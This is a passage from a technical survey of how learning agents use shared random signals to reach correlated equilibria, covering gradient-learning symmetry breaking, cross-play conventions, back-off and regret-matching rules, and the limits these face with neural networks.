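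Using a continuous signal fixes the proof. Let u be a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1, which both drivers see. A goes when u is below 1/2 by day and below 3/4 at night, and B goes whenever A stops. In general, in each state s, the agents divide the interval from 0 to 1 into one stretch for each joint action a, with length π_C(a | s). They all know s and u, so they all select the same joint action. The distribution of u never changes. With N equally likely values instead of a continuous signal, they can match each of the controller's probabilities to within 1/N.

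The theorem is therefore correct for continuous signals, although the published proof does not establish it. SIC, the training method that Chen and colleagues propose, draws a continuous signal from a normal distribution, and the agents learn to divide its range into regions. These regions can provide the repair if they vary with the state. Agents with a signal cannot behave in any way that the controller cannot, although Chen and colleagues remark that the agents might have an even larger set of policies. Averaged over the signal, the agents' behaviour in each state is a distribution over joint actions, and the controller can use that distribution directly.

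A team benefits from matching the controller's full range of joint behaviour mainly when its opponent adapts. Chen and colleagues treat opponents as part of the environment, but if an opponent's behaviour were fixed, some deterministic joint plan would do as well as any mixture of plans.

### One draw per game, and unequal knowledge

The theorem compares policies one state at a time, and a controller can make a new draw at every step, but Chen and colleagues draw the signal only once per *episode* (one complete play of the game). Suppose an episode consists of two rounds of the balanced matching game, and the opponent sees the result of the first round before the second. If the team goes left in both rounds when the coin lands heads and right in both when it lands tails, it expects K/2 in the first round and nothing in the second, because by then the opponent knows how the coin landed.

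Members who can count the rounds can avoid this with a signal that has four equally likely values, one for each sequence of two sides. They then expect K/2 in each round. A continuous signal is enough for any number of rounds, since the members can use a new binary digit of u in each round.

Carminati and colleagues assume that players always know how many moves have taken place. A joint plan drawn before play can then reproduce any random behaviour, including new coin tosses later on. Without that assumption, a player may face the same situation twice without knowing it, and a plan drawn in advance must prescribe the same action both times. Game theorists call this absentmindedness. A neural network whose only inputs are the state and the signal has this problem whenever a state recurs. It can still randomise privately, but it cannot make a new random draw jointly with its teammates.

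The continuous signal also works only if every agent sees the state. If one team member holds a card that the other cannot see, the two cannot divide the interval the same way for each card. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents with partial observations may need to communicate for the method to be correct in theory.

A shared signal can help one team member pass a fact to another in secret, even though the signal doesn't contain the fact. In an example from Carminati and colleagues, one member learns a random bit and then publicly announces a bit. A teammate and an opponent both guess the original bit, and the team wins only if the teammate is right and the opponent is wrong. Without a shared coin flip, the team can guarantee a win only a quarter of the time, because the opponent learns as much from the announcement as the teammate does. If the two members share a secret coin flip,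 the first can announce the true bit on heads and the opposite bit on tails. The teammate can then always work out the original bit, while the opponent can only guess, so the team wins half the time.

This trick works only if the informed member can make a move that the teammate sees. Celli and Gatti describe a game in which one member, a "spy", sees which of m actions the opponent has chosen but has no choices to make. The other member must match the opponent's action. If the spy could talk to the other member during play, the team would always win. With only a draw before play, the team can guarantee no more than a 1/m chance of winning. The loss may be much smaller in typical games. In randomly generated three-player games with about 2,000 possible outcomes, Celli and Gatti found that communication during play multiplied the payoff the team could guarantee by less than 2 on average, although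 the factor can exceed 45 in games of that size.

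## How meaning grows from a random start: a small mathematical model

A team that shares a secret signal can guarantee a higher expected payoff against an opponent than it could if its members randomised independently. But the members have to learn what to do at each value of the signal, and at first they respond to every value in much the same, nearly random way. A model small enough to work out by hand shows how they can come to agree, and why they may agree on behaviour that doesn't depend on the signal.

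Two agents see a signal z, which takes one of n equally likely values, and each picks left or right. Both earn 1 if they pick the same side and 0 otherwise. Agent 1 goes left with probability p₁(z) and agent 2 with probability p₂(z), so their expected reward is

J = (1/n) Σ [p₁(z) · p₂(z) + (1 − p₁(z)) · (1 − p₂(z))], summed over the values z.

The agents learn by gradient ascent. At each update, an agent changes its probabilities in proportion to the gradient, which is the rate at which J rises as they rise. For agent 1 the gradient is

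∂J/∂p₁(z) = (2 · p₂(z) − 1)/n.

Agent 1 therefore goes left more often on blue if agent 2 goes left on blue more than half the time, and less often otherwise. The gradient is divided by n because each value occurs in only one round out of n. Agent 2's gradient is the same with the agents swapped.

### An unstable balance

If both agents go left with probability exactly 1/2, both gradients are zero and nothing changes. Let d₁ and d₂ be the agents' leans, meaning how far their probabilities for some value z are above or below 1/2. With step size η, an update gives

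new d₁ = d₁ + (2η/n) · d₂ and new d₂ = d₂ + (2η/n) · d₁.

Adding the equations shows that the sum of the leans is multiplied by 1 + 2η/n at every update, and subtracting them shows that the difference is multiplied by 1 − 2η/n. The agents' disagreement fades while any lean they share grows, until their probabilities both reach 0 or both reach 1. The side they end on depends only on whether the sum was positive or negative at the start. Researchers call this *symmetry breaking* because the agents come to favour one side even though left and right are interchangeable in the game.

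Here is a run with two signal values and η = 0.2, so that each update multiplies the sum by 1.2 and the difference by 0.8:

| Updates | Blue: p₁, p₂ | White: p₁, p₂ | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.530, 0.490 | 0.480, 0.510 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.531, 0.518 | 0.483, 0.492 | 0.501 |
| 10 | 0.564, 0.560 | 0.467, 0.471 | 0.505 |
| 15 | 0.655, 0.653 | 0.422, 0.423 | 0.530 |
| 20 | 0.884, 0.883 | 0.308, 0.308 | 0.684 |
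| 26 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1.000 |

At first, agent 2 leaned slightly right on blue, but agent 1's lean to the left was stronger. The two colours never affected each other. The reward barely changed for ten updates because its gain over 1/2 is the average of 2 · d₁ · d₂, and the product of two small leans is tiny. A learning curve can therefore look flat while a convention is already forming.

Other games have the same instability. In *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games*, Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2013) analysed gradient ascent in all two-player, two-action games. Let u be the sum of player 1's payoffs when the actions match minus the sum when they differ, and let u′ be the same for player 2. Deviations from the balance point grow or shrink at the rates ±√(u · u′). Players with a shared reward have u = u′, so unless u is zero, one rate is positive and the probabilities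 move to the edge of their range. In the matching game, u = u′ = 2. If the players' interests are opposed, u · u′ is negative, the rates are imaginary and the probabilities can circle forever.

Toonsi and Shamma (2023) show in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* that, with more players, the rates at a fully mixed equilibrium add up to zero if rewards come from pairwise interactions. The rates cannot all be negative, so ordinary gradient learners do not return to the equilibrium once they have left it. A learning rule with extra internal variables can hold two agents at the mixed equilibrium of a coordination game, but only if the rule is itself unstable, and Toonsi and Shamma consider such a rule unsuitable as a model of learning.

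### When the agents should differ

If the agents instead earn 1 for picking different sides, agent 1's gradient becomes (1 − 2 · p₂(z))/n. The sum of the leans then shrinks and the difference between them grows. From the same start as before, after 18 updates agent 1 always goes left on blue and agent 2 always goes right. On white they settle into the opposite roles after 20 updates. If we replace "left" with "go" and "right" with "stop", this is a convention for the junction. On each colour, the car that was slightly more inclined to go at the start goes and the other stops.

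The difference can grow only if it starts out nonzero. Two agents that run the same policy on identical inputs start with a difference of zero, which stays zero when multiplied by 1.2. Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026), in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, trained agents with fully shared parameters on this game. Standard methods stayed near a success rate of 0.5, the rate for random play. The agents succeeded every time when each drew its own random number at every step, all of them saw all the numbers, and each ignored any teammate with a lower number. These numbers have no more content than the lamp's colours, but they rank the agents, which a public colour cannot do. As at the junction, a public signal is enough once each agent has its own rule for responding to it. The construction in *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation* (2026) works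 this way.

But when agents should match, sharing parameters helps. The two agents' leans are then always equal, so they cannot cancel out. Both agents' experience also updates the same parameters, so each update multiplies the lean by 1.4 instead of 1.2. If both agents start with a lean of 0.01, they settle after 12 updates with shared parameters and after 22 with separate ones. Celli and colleagues found it essential for teammates to share the networks that process the signal.

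### Why the signal may stay meaningless

In the run above, the agents settled on left for blue and right for white by chance. If the starting leans on the two colours are independent and equally likely to favour either side, the agents settle on the same side for both colours in half of all starts. They then match every time and earn the full reward while ignoring the lamp. Likewise, when the agents should take different actions, the same car gets the road on both colours in half of all starts. With four signal values, all four lead to the same action in only one start out of eight, but the agents earn no more when their actions vary with the signal.

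For neural networks, even one half is probably too high. The same weights process both colours, so an untrained network tends to respond to them similarly. If the sum of the agents' leans on blue and the sum of their leans on white are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9, the two sums have opposite signs in only 14% of starts. With a correlation of 0.99, they do so in 4.5%.

Suppose the agents' leans add up to 0.02 on blue and 0.01 on white. This is a common lean of 0.015 plus a colour-dependent part, which is +0.005 on blue and −0.005 on white. In the matching game, both parts grow at the same rate. The common lean started out larger, so the agents end up going left on both colours. Neither agent can then gain by changing its action on white alone.

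Random rewards also make a weak response to the signal hard to detect. If agent 2 goes left on blue with probability 0.51, agent 1 gains only 0.02 per round by going left on blue instead of right. Each reward is 0 or 1, so agent 1 would have to try each action about 5,000 times on blue, or play about 20,000 rounds in all, before the difference reached two standard errors. Chen and colleagues therefore had reason to worry that agents would dismiss the signal as noise. They add a training bonus for mutual information between the signal and the agents' actions. This rewards agents for making their actions depend on the signal, whether or not that helps them in the game.

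### Making varied behaviour pay

The game itself favours using the signal only if the agents lose something by always doing the same thing. For example, two farmhands who have to choose the same field as each other will harvest less if they always choose the same one and never let it rest. Suppose the expected reward falls by c · m², where m is the sum of the agents' leans averaged over all signal values. Always using one field then lowers their expected reward by c. The common lean now grows at a rate proportional to 2 − 4c instead of 2, while the part that depends on the signal grows as before. If c is greater than 1/2, the common lean dies out and only a response to the signal can grow. The same calculation applies at the junction if rewards fall when one car gets every turn, with the difference between the cars' leans in place of the sum.

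An adaptive opponent can have a similar effect. The opponent guesses which side the team will pick, guessing left with probability q. If the members pick the same side, they earn 3 when the opponent guesses wrong and lose 1 when it guesses right. If they pick different sides, they get nothing. The opponent receives the negative of the team's payoff and also learns by gradient steps.

Without a signal, the agents can go round in circles:

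- A slight common lean to the left grows, because each member does better by matching the other.
- The opponent guesses left more and more often.
- A member whose teammate always goes left expects 3(1 − q) − q = 3 − 4q from going left and nothing from going right. Once q exceeds 3/4, both members start to move right.
- The opponent follows them, and the same thing happens on the other side.

Celli and colleagues saw this kind of cycling when they trained a team without signals. In the two-player games with opposed interests that Singh and colleagues studied, the swings near the balance point stay the same size. Here they grow, because the teammates also reinforce each other. In *Towards convergence to Nash equilibria in two-team zero-sum games*, Kalogiannis, Panageas and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2021) prove that for a family of games between two teams of two, ordinary gradient learning and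 three refinements of it all fail to converge to the mixed equilibrium, even when they start near it. They also propose a method with a stabilising feedback term that converges under some conditions. But in the guessing game, the team earns only 1/2 per round at the mixed equilibrium, so stopping the cycle there would not make up for the lack of a signal.

Now the team can see a lamp with two equally likely colours, but the opponent cannot. The opponent can react only to how often the team goes left overall, so it pushes against the common lean and has no effect on the part that depends on the colour. If everyone learns at the same speed in small steps, the common lean swings back and forth, and its swings grow at half the rate of the colour-dependent part. When the colour-dependent part has grown 200-fold, the swings have grown only by the square root of 200, or about 14-fold.

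From the earlier start of 0.02 on blue and 0.01 on white, the colour-dependent part reaches its full size of 1 while the common lean is still at most about 0.2. The agents settle on left for blue and right for white and earn 1 per round, whereas with matching alone they would have settled on left for both. The opponent does not guarantee this outcome. If the common lean starts so large that both agents reach certainty on both colours first, no difference between the colours remains to grow.

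### Conventions that do not fit together

Even when the game rewards varied behaviour, it rewards "left on blue, right on white" and the reverse equally. Across separate training runs, pairs of agents will adopt each convention about equally often. Both work perfectly within a pair, but agents that learned opposite conventions never match. Researchers call the score of agents that trained together *self-play* and the score of agents from separate training runs *cross-play*. For the lamp, average self-play would be 1 and average cross-play 1/2, no better than for untrained agents.

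*Learning to Coordinate with Humans using Action Features* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports a close parallel in a game where one agent shows a card as a hint and another guesses the target card. With one network design, the training runs split into two groups. Agents in one group hinted with cards similar to the target, and agents in the other used dissimilar cards. Agents from different runs coordinated almost perfectly when they belonged to the same group and almost never when they didn't.

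The mismatch can be severe in larger games. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. The maximum score is 25. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, trained agents with a small and a larger *entropy bonus*, an extra incentive to keep choices random during training:

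| Players | Small bonus: self-play | Small bonus: cross-play | Larger bonus: self-play | Larger bonus: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

Forkel and colleagues also prove that if the entropy bonus is large enough, exact gradient learning leads to the same policy from every start, and that this policy respects all the game's symmetries. Such a policy can still be excellent in Hanabi, but it cannot use a signal without content. In the matching game, a bonus of α times each agent's entropy changes the growth rate of the leans' sum from 2/n to (2 − 4α)/n. If α is greater than 1/2, the agents stay at 50–50 on every colour.

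Any other training method that also preserves symmetry would have the same problem. Swapping the names of two equally likely colours changes no rewards, which was the test for an empty signal. A policy that has this symmetry must treat both colours alike, so it ignores the lamp.

The same objection applies to Other-Play, a method from 2020 that shuffles interchangeable labels during training so that agents cannot rely on them. Other-Play is fairly robust in ordinary games. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) trained agents on Yokai, another cooperative card game, using 11 variants of the Other-Play code. Cross-play averaged 4.89 between runs of the same variant and 4.85 between different variants. But in the matching game with a lamp, shuffling the names of left and right independently for each agent would make every policy match half the time, so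 the agents would have nothing to learn.

Agents can also keep their conventions and adapt to new partners. In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) group trained agents by convention, based on how well they score with one another. They then train a new agent with partners that can each follow only some of these conventions, so that it learns to test which ones a partner can follow and steer it towards the best of them. With the lamp, an agent with memory would need to see a fixed partner's action only once for each colour.

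In the newest results, language models write policies as computer code. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) asked models to write programs that would cooperate with independently written ones in the simulated kitchen Overcooked V2. On one layout, conventionally trained agents scored 172 in self-play and 36 in cross-play, while programs by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 200 and 196. On another, the conventional agents scored 194 in self-play and −30 in cross-play, while Fable's programs scored 231 and 218. Programs by Claude Opus 5 still did much worse in cross-play on that second layout, scoring 120 compared with 209 in self-play.

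These programs had to agree on how to work in a kitchen, not on what an arbitrary colour means. Copies of one model might still agree about a lamp if they share a habit, such as assigning "left" to the first colour listed, but Chirra and colleagues did not test this. They did show that a convention can be supplied in words. When they gave the models a written description of the conventions human Hanabi players use, the resulting programs cooperated better than earlier methods did with a bot that follows those conventions.

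## Learning rules with proofs of convergence

Gradient learners in the matching game learned to choose the same side as each other whatever the lamp's colour, but half the time they chose the same side for both colours, so the lamp made no difference. Researchers have proved where agents using some other learning rules end up and how long they take to get there. Most of these rules store a separate action for each signal value or keep a record of past play, and the proofs depend on this.

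### Backing off after a collision

Cigler and Faltings (2014), in *Decentralized Anti-coordination Through Multi-agent Learning*, study N agents that want to transmit over C radio channels, with at least as many agents as channels. An agent that transmits alone on a channel earns 1, an agent that stays quiet earns 0, and agents that collide each pay a cost c. With two agents and one channel, this is a version of the junction. In the equilibrium where both agents randomise, each transmits with probability 1/(c + 1) and expects to earn nothing. (The paper gives this as the probability of staying quiet, which is a slip.)

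In every round, all the agents see the same signal, a whole number from 0 to K − 1, which could come from a common clock or from the decimal part of a stock price. Apart from the signal, an agent that transmits learns only whether it succeeded, and an agent that stays quiet can watch one channel and learn whether it was free. No agent needs to know how many others there are.

Each agent keeps a table with one entry per signal value. The entry is either a channel number or 0, which means "stay quiet". The agent then follows these steps:

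1. At the start, it fills every entry with a randomly chosen channel.
2. In each round, it looks up the entry for the current signal value and transmits on that channel. If the entry is 0, it watches a random channel instead.
3. If it transmitted successfully, it leaves the entry alone. If it collided, it changes the entry to 0 with probability p.
4. If it watched a channel and found it free, it writes that channel into the entry.

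Suppose four agents share two channels and p is 1/2. When the signal is blue, A, B and C start on channel 1 and D starts on channel 2. D succeeds and keeps its entry. A, B and C collide, and each changes its entry to 0 with probability 1/2. If only A and B do so, the entries for blue stop changing, because C and D transmit on every later blue signal and A and B find every channel they watch busy. If all three change to 0, channel 1 is free the next time the signal is blue. Each of the three watches it with probability 1/2, and those that watch it claim it, so they may collide again.

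The agents run identical programs, but they can end up acting differently because each makes its own random choices. With two agents, one channel and p = 1/2, exactly one agent backs off after a collision half the time, which settles the colour. A quarter of the time both agents stay and collide again, and a quarter of the time both back off, leave one round idle and then collide again. The average number t of blue rounds before one agent has the channel to itself therefore satisfies t = 1 + t/4 + (1 + t)/4, so t = 2.5.

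In general, Cigler and Faltings prove that the expected number of rounds until every signal value is settled grows no faster than

(K log K + 2K) · C/(1 − p) · (C + (log N)/p).

The number of agents appears only as a logarithm, so the last term is twice as large for 4,096 agents as for 64. The K log K term accounts for the time random signals take to produce every value often enough. In simulations with 64 agents and 32 channels, convergence time grew roughly in proportion to K.

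### More signals make the outcome fairer

Once a signal value is settled, the same C agents transmit whenever it comes up. Every agent has the same chance, C/N, of being one of them, and the chances for different signal values are independent. The more signal values there are, the more evenly the agents' luck averages out. Cigler and Faltings measure fairness with the Jain index, which is 1 if all agents transmit equally often. If X is the number of signal values on which an agent transmits, the index is

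J = E[X]² / E[X²] = CK / (CK + N − C).

For four agents, this gives:

| Signal values | Two channels | One channel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 27 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

Agents need more signal values when channels are scarce. To reach 0.9, 64 agents need 9 signal values with 32 channels and 567 with one channel. With two cars and two colours, one car still wins both colours in half of all runs, as it did with gradient learners whose initial leanings were independent. The outcome is fairer if agents back off more readily the more signal values they already hold.

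The rule works well with a noisy signal. With 32 agents, throughput dropped noticeably only when about one observation in ten was wrong. The rule works less well when agents join over time. In one simulation with a single channel, a quarter of the agents settled first and the others joined one by one. The last quarter to join ended up with about 4.5 times the throughput of the first quarter if newcomers began by transmitting on every signal value, but only about a fifth as much if they began more cautiously.

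When learning ends, no agent can gain by changing its table, so the outcome is a correlated equilibrium. But an agent can gain by departing from the rule during learning. If it never backs off after a collision, the others eventually give way and it wins every signal value. Cigler and Faltings acknowledge this and assume the agents are willing to cooperate.

### Committing to a map from numbers to actions

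The back-off rule works for one kind of game, but *Learning Efficient Correlated Equilibria* (Borowski, Marden and Shamma, 2015) gives a much slower rule that works for almost any finite game. The only exceptions are games in which some group of agents cannot affect anyone outside the group.

In each round, all agents see the same new random number between 0 and 1. An agent's strategy divides this range into equal parts, up to some maximum number, and assigns an action to each part. With three actions and at most two parts, an agent has twelve strategies, three with a single part, which always take the same action, and nine with two parts.

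Every agent has a baseline strategy and a mood, which is either content or discontent. Learning proceeds in periods of three long phases, and an agent never changes its strategy within a phase:

1. In the evaluation phase, each agent plays its baseline strategy and records its average payoff.
2. In the trial phase, a content agent nearly always repeats its baseline, but occasionally tries one fixed action throughout. A discontent agent picks any of its strategies at random.
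3. In the acceptance phase, a content agent that experimented keeps the new action only if it earned clearly more than the baseline. A discontent agent repeats its trial strategy.

A content agent that did not experiment becomes discontent if its payoff falls clearly below the baseline. A discontent agent with average payoff u, on a scale from 0 to 1, becomes content with probability ε^(1−u), where ε is a small number that also controls how often content agents experiment. If ε is 0.01, this probability is about 0.40 at a payoff of 0.8 and 0.10 at a payoff of 0.5. The probability that two discontent agents with average payoffs u₁ and u₂ become content at the same time is ε^(2−u₁−u₂), so the process favours a high total payoff.

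Borowski and colleagues prove that if the agents' strategies can produce at least one coarse correlated equilibrium, the agents will eventually play the one with the highest total payoff with high probability. A small enough ε keeps this probability above any chosen level below 1, such as 99%, at every sufficiently late time. If their strategies cannot produce any coarse correlated equilibrium, the same holds for the joint strategy with the highest total payoff. The agents never settle permanently, because they keep experimenting.

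Borowski and colleagues simulated the rule on a game in which the row player chooses T, M or B and the column player chooses L, M or R. Only four of the nine combinations pay anything:

| Row player's action | Column player's action | Row player earns | Column player earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | R | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| B | L | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| T | M | 0 | 1 |
| M | L | 1 | 0 |

In the best coarse correlated equilibrium, the agents play T and R half the time and B and L the other half, for an average payoff of 0.8 each. In the second half of the simulations, they spent 9% of the time in this equilibrium with ε = 0.15, 16% with 0.1, 84% with 0.015 and 87% with 0.01. Smaller values of ε should raise this share further, but Borowski and colleagues did not try them because learning becomes very slow.

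The proof requires phases of more than 1/ε⁵ rounds for two agents, which is over 10 billion rounds when ε is 0.01. The simulations replaced ε in this formula with a fixed 0.14, which still gives phases of more than 18,000 rounds.

The outcome in this game is also less stable than it looks. The column player sees the random number and so knows when the row player is about to play T. It could then play M instead of R, which would earn it 1 instead of 0.75 and raise its average to 0.925. The row player has the same incentive to deviate when the column player is about to play L. If both deviated, they would average only 0.5 each.

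Agents that are content never discover this, because they experiment only with fixed actions. Always playing M earns the column player 0.5, less than 0.8. The rule therefore suits a designer who controls every agent's program. Self-interested agents that could experiment with responses to the signal would leave this outcome. This agrees with the earlier result that a public signal gives them only mixtures of Nash equilibria in a single meeting.

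### When past play does the correlating

Agents can also learn correlated behaviour without a signal. Hart and Mas-Colell's *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* describes a rule for this, called *regret matching*. For each alternative action, a player calculates how much more it would have earned by choosing that alternative in all the rounds where it played its most recent action. This amount, averaged over all rounds so far, is the player's regret for that alternative. The player switches to each alternative with a probability proportional to that regret, and otherwise repeats its last action.

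For example, suppose two cars have played Chicken ten times with the payoffs used earlier. A yielded in six of those meetings. B also yielded in five of the six and went in the other. If A had gone instead each time, it would have gained 1 five times and lost 2 once, for a net gain of 3, or 0.3 per meeting over all ten. If A yielded last time, it now goes with probability 0.3/μ, where μ is a constant that controls how readily players switch. With μ = 10, this probability is 3%.

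If all players follow this procedure, the proportions in which they have played the joint actions approach the set of correlated equilibria with probability one. The players choose independently in each round, but their probabilities depend on a history they have all seen. Hart and Mas-Colell call this common history a natural coordination device.

The proportions approach the set but may not settle on one equilibrium in it. They either converge to a Nash equilibrium in which no player randomises or keep returning to points outside the set, though these points get ever closer to it.

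The chance of repeating the last action is essential because, without it, two players who want to match but start with different actions could both switch every time and never match. The back-off rule avoids a similar problem because each agent backs off only with probability p.

Foster and Vohra (1997), in *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium*, reach a similar result through forecasts. Forecasts are *calibrated* if they match observed frequencies. For example, the other car goes in 30% of the meetings for which the forecast was 30%. If both players make calibrated forecasts of each other's actions and choose the best response to them, with a fixed rule for breaking ties, their average play approaches the set of correlated equilibria. The correlation again arises because the players base their forecasts on past play.

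An example from Foster and Vohra shows why the condition about ties matters. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Both players forecast heads with probability 1/2 every time, so both actions look equally good. If both break the tie by playing heads in even rounds and tails in odd ones, their forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the coins always match and the same player always loses. The round number acts as a shared signal that the losing player doesn't use when forecasting.

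Foster and Vohra also prove that, for any correlated equilibrium of almost every game, some calibrated forecasts lead to it. But in their proof, both players' forecasts follow a schedule fixed in advance, so the result does not explain how players who have not coordinated beforehand would arrive at a particular equilibrium, such as a fair one.

Cigler and Faltings tried regret matching and another regret-based rule on the channel game. Both always ended with the same C agents transmitting in every round, which avoided collisions but meant the other agents never transmitted. Both rules were also slower than the back-off rule with one signal value. A shared signal gives the agents several separate chances to divide the channels, although these outcomes are still possible.

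People without a signal also reach different outcomes in different games. *On the empirical relevance of correlated equilibrium* (Friedman, Rabanal and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments on this. In Chicken, average play was close to one player always going and the other always yielding in some treatments, and collusive in others. In a game resembling rock-paper-scissors, average play was close to a correlated equilibrium more efficient than the only Nash equilibrium.

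### Evolution with and without signals

Evolutionary models assume even less of the individual than regret matching does. Each member of a large population follows a fixed rule, and rules with above-average payoffs become more common. In the best-known version, the *replicator dynamics*, a rule's share of the population grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the average payoff.

This process can fail to reach any correlated equilibrium. *Evolutionary dynamics may eliminate all strategies used in correlated equilibrium* (Viossat) gives counterexamples that add a fourth action to rock-paper-scissors. In one, a win earns 0.1, a loss earns −1 and a draw earns 0. The fourth action earns −0.2 against each of the other three and 0 against itself, and the other three each earn −0.1 against it. In the only correlated equilibrium, everyone plays the fourth action.

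The fourth action does better than the others when rock, paper and scissors are equally common, because those three then average −0.3 against one another. But from many starting points, the population cycles from mostly rock to mostly paper to mostly scissors, and spends more and more time close to one of these extremes. Nearly everyone then draws and earns about 0, while the fourth action earns −0.2 and dies out. Viossat shows that the same happens in a range of similar games and under several other evolutionary processes.

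Koch (2008), in *Evolution and Correlated Equilibrium*, obtains a more positive result by letting individuals respond to signals that do not affect payoffs. The strategies that spread are then rules that assign an action to each signal. Koch proves that if everyone follows a *strict* correlated equilibrium, in which any departure by one player lowers that player's payoff, the population returns to it after any small disturbance.

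In one of Koch's examples, Chicken with the three-colour lamp, drivers who follow the signals earn 5 on average, and a driver using any other rule against them earns at most 4.67. Evolution can therefore sustain an outcome that is not a mixture of Nash equilibria.

Koch's result is consistent with Viossat's. In Viossat's game, the state in which everyone plays the fourth action is also stable, since a player who departs from it alone lowers their own payoff by 0.1. But from many starting points, the population does not reach that state. Similarly, Koch's theorem shows that a convention can persist, not that it will form. At the junction where exactly one car has to go, all four successful patterns are stable, including the two in which the cars ignore the lamp.

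The positive result also requires a signal that nobody can influence. In the Chicken example, the A drivers earn 7 on blue, so they want blue to come up more often. Koch shows that when no two outcomes give any player the same payoff, the only stable patterns in which nobody has a reason to tamper with the signal are those where everyone ignores it and always plays the same strict Nash equilibrium.

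### Markov games and the shared seed

All these results are about one game played repeatedly under the same conditions. In most reinforcement learning, the agents' actions also change the state they face next, a setting called a *Markov game*. *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (Yorulmaz and Basar, 2025) extends regret-based learning to Markov games with finitely many states and actions and episodes of fixed length.

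After T rounds of learning, the most any player could gain by switching from the learned joint policy to one of its own is bounded by a constant times (log T)/T. The best earlier bound for coarse correlated equilibria in Markov games was proportional to (log T)⁵/T. When T is a million, ignoring constant factors, the new bound is about 0.000014 and the earlier one is about 0.5.

The guarantee applies to a mixture of all the policies from training, and the players need a shared random draw to play that mixture. At each step of an episode, the draw picks one of the earlier training rounds, and every player acts as it did in that round. Suppose that at the junction A went and B stopped in half of the training rounds, and the reverse happened in the other half. If both cars use the same past round, exactly one goes. If each car picks a round independently, or averages its own policies, they do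 no better than with private coins. Yorulmaz and Basar include the shared draw in their definition of a correlated policy, as a random seed chosen at the start of each episode.

The learning rules differ in what the agents must share, both while they learn and when they use what they have learned:

| Rule | Shared during learning | Shared during use |
|---|---|---|
| Cigler and Faltings | The signal | The same signal |
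| Borowski and colleagues | A random number each round | A random number each round |
| Hart and Mas-Colell; Foster and Vohra | The history of play | A random draw from past rounds, unless learning continues |
| Yorulmaz and Basar | No signal | A random seed that selects past policies |

For self-interested players, the draw after regret matching should also be private, as in Chicken. A mediator would pick a past round and tell each player only its own action in that round. The guarantee for Markov games is weaker because it covers only players who deviate without using the seed.

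### Agents that model what they observe

In work on *empirical-evidence equilibria*, agents do not know how their observations arise. Each agent uses a simple model to predict what it will observe, and chooses the best actions according to that model. In equilibrium, the model's predictions match the frequencies the agent observes. Dudebout and Shamma (2014) prove that exogenous empirical-evidence equilibria yield correlated equilibria in repeated games in which players see each other's actions (*Exogenous empirical-evidence equilibria in perfect-monitoring repeated games yield correlated equilibria*).

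Here, "exogenous" means that the agent treats its observations as coming from outside, although they include the actions of other agents who may be reacting to it. It therefore has no reason to give up payoff now to influence others later, and chooses the best action for the present round. If its predictions are right on average for each state of its memory, it cannot gain by always replacing one action with another, which is the condition for a correlated equilibrium. The argument is close to the one for calibrated forecasts, with the agent's memory in place of the forecast.

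A truly exogenous signal fits such a model perfectly, but predicting the lamp does not help a driver who cannot predict the other car. In *Learning Empirical Evidence Equilibria under Weak Environmental Coupling*, Hamed, Marden and Shamma (2026) study whether agents reach these equilibria when each repeatedly updates its model and its estimates of each action's value. They prove that the learning converges if a suitable equilibrium exists and the agents' actions influence their surroundings weakly enough. In a numerical example with two agents, the learning converged when this influence was at 90% of its full strength, but one agent's strategy cycled at full strength.

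If the agents had no influence on one another, each would face a separate problem and would always converge. At the junction, the drivers influence each other strongly. The cars cannot affect the lamp, but the most important thing each driver observes is what the other car does, which depends entirely on the other driver. The theorem of Hamed and colleagues therefore does not guarantee that the cars will learn a convention.

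### How far the assumptions hold for neural networks

The fairness result for the back-off rule requires each signal value to have its own entry. A neural network uses the same weights for every value, so an agent that wins on blue is more likely to win on white as well. If ρ is the correlation between winning on any two signal values, the Jain index becomes

J = 1 / (1 + (N − C)/(CK) · (1 + (K − 1)ρ)).

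For four agents with two channels and nine signal values, a correlation of 0.5 lowers the index from 0.90 to 0.64. Adding signals helps very little at that correlation, because the index cannot exceed 0.67. A designer could avoid this by giving each signal value its own set of weights, but that part of the network would then effectively be a table.

The back-off rule also relies on agents not changing an entry once it succeeds. A network may not do this, because training on white can change its response to blue, and its action probabilities usually stay somewhat above 0 and below 1, especially with an entropy bonus. Small errors add up when there are many agents. If 32 agents share one channel and each of the 31 that should stay quiet transmits 1% of the time, they spoil about 27% of the remaining agent's transmissions.

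Borowski and colleagues' rule requires agents to keep their strategies fixed for whole phases so that other agents can measure their own payoffs accurately. A designer could freeze the networks between updates, but not for billions of rounds. Discontent agents also have to find good strategies by picking at random, which is feasible with twelve strategies but not with all the policies a network can represent.

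Hart and Mas-Colell describe a version of regret matching that doesn't require players to know what other actions would have earned, which reinforcement learners don't observe. Players instead estimate the payoff of an alternative from the rounds in which they chose it. However, the history of play correlates the players' actions, and a network whose only input is the current signal has no access to that history. The proofs also concern average play over the whole of training, whereas developers usually keep only the final network. To use the average, they would have to store many earlier versions and have the agents choose among them with a shared random draw.

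Yorulmaz and Basar's method also assumes that each player knows its exact expected reward for every action in every state, and the exact probabilities of the next state. Networks have to estimate both from samples, so the (log T)/T rate does not carry over to them.

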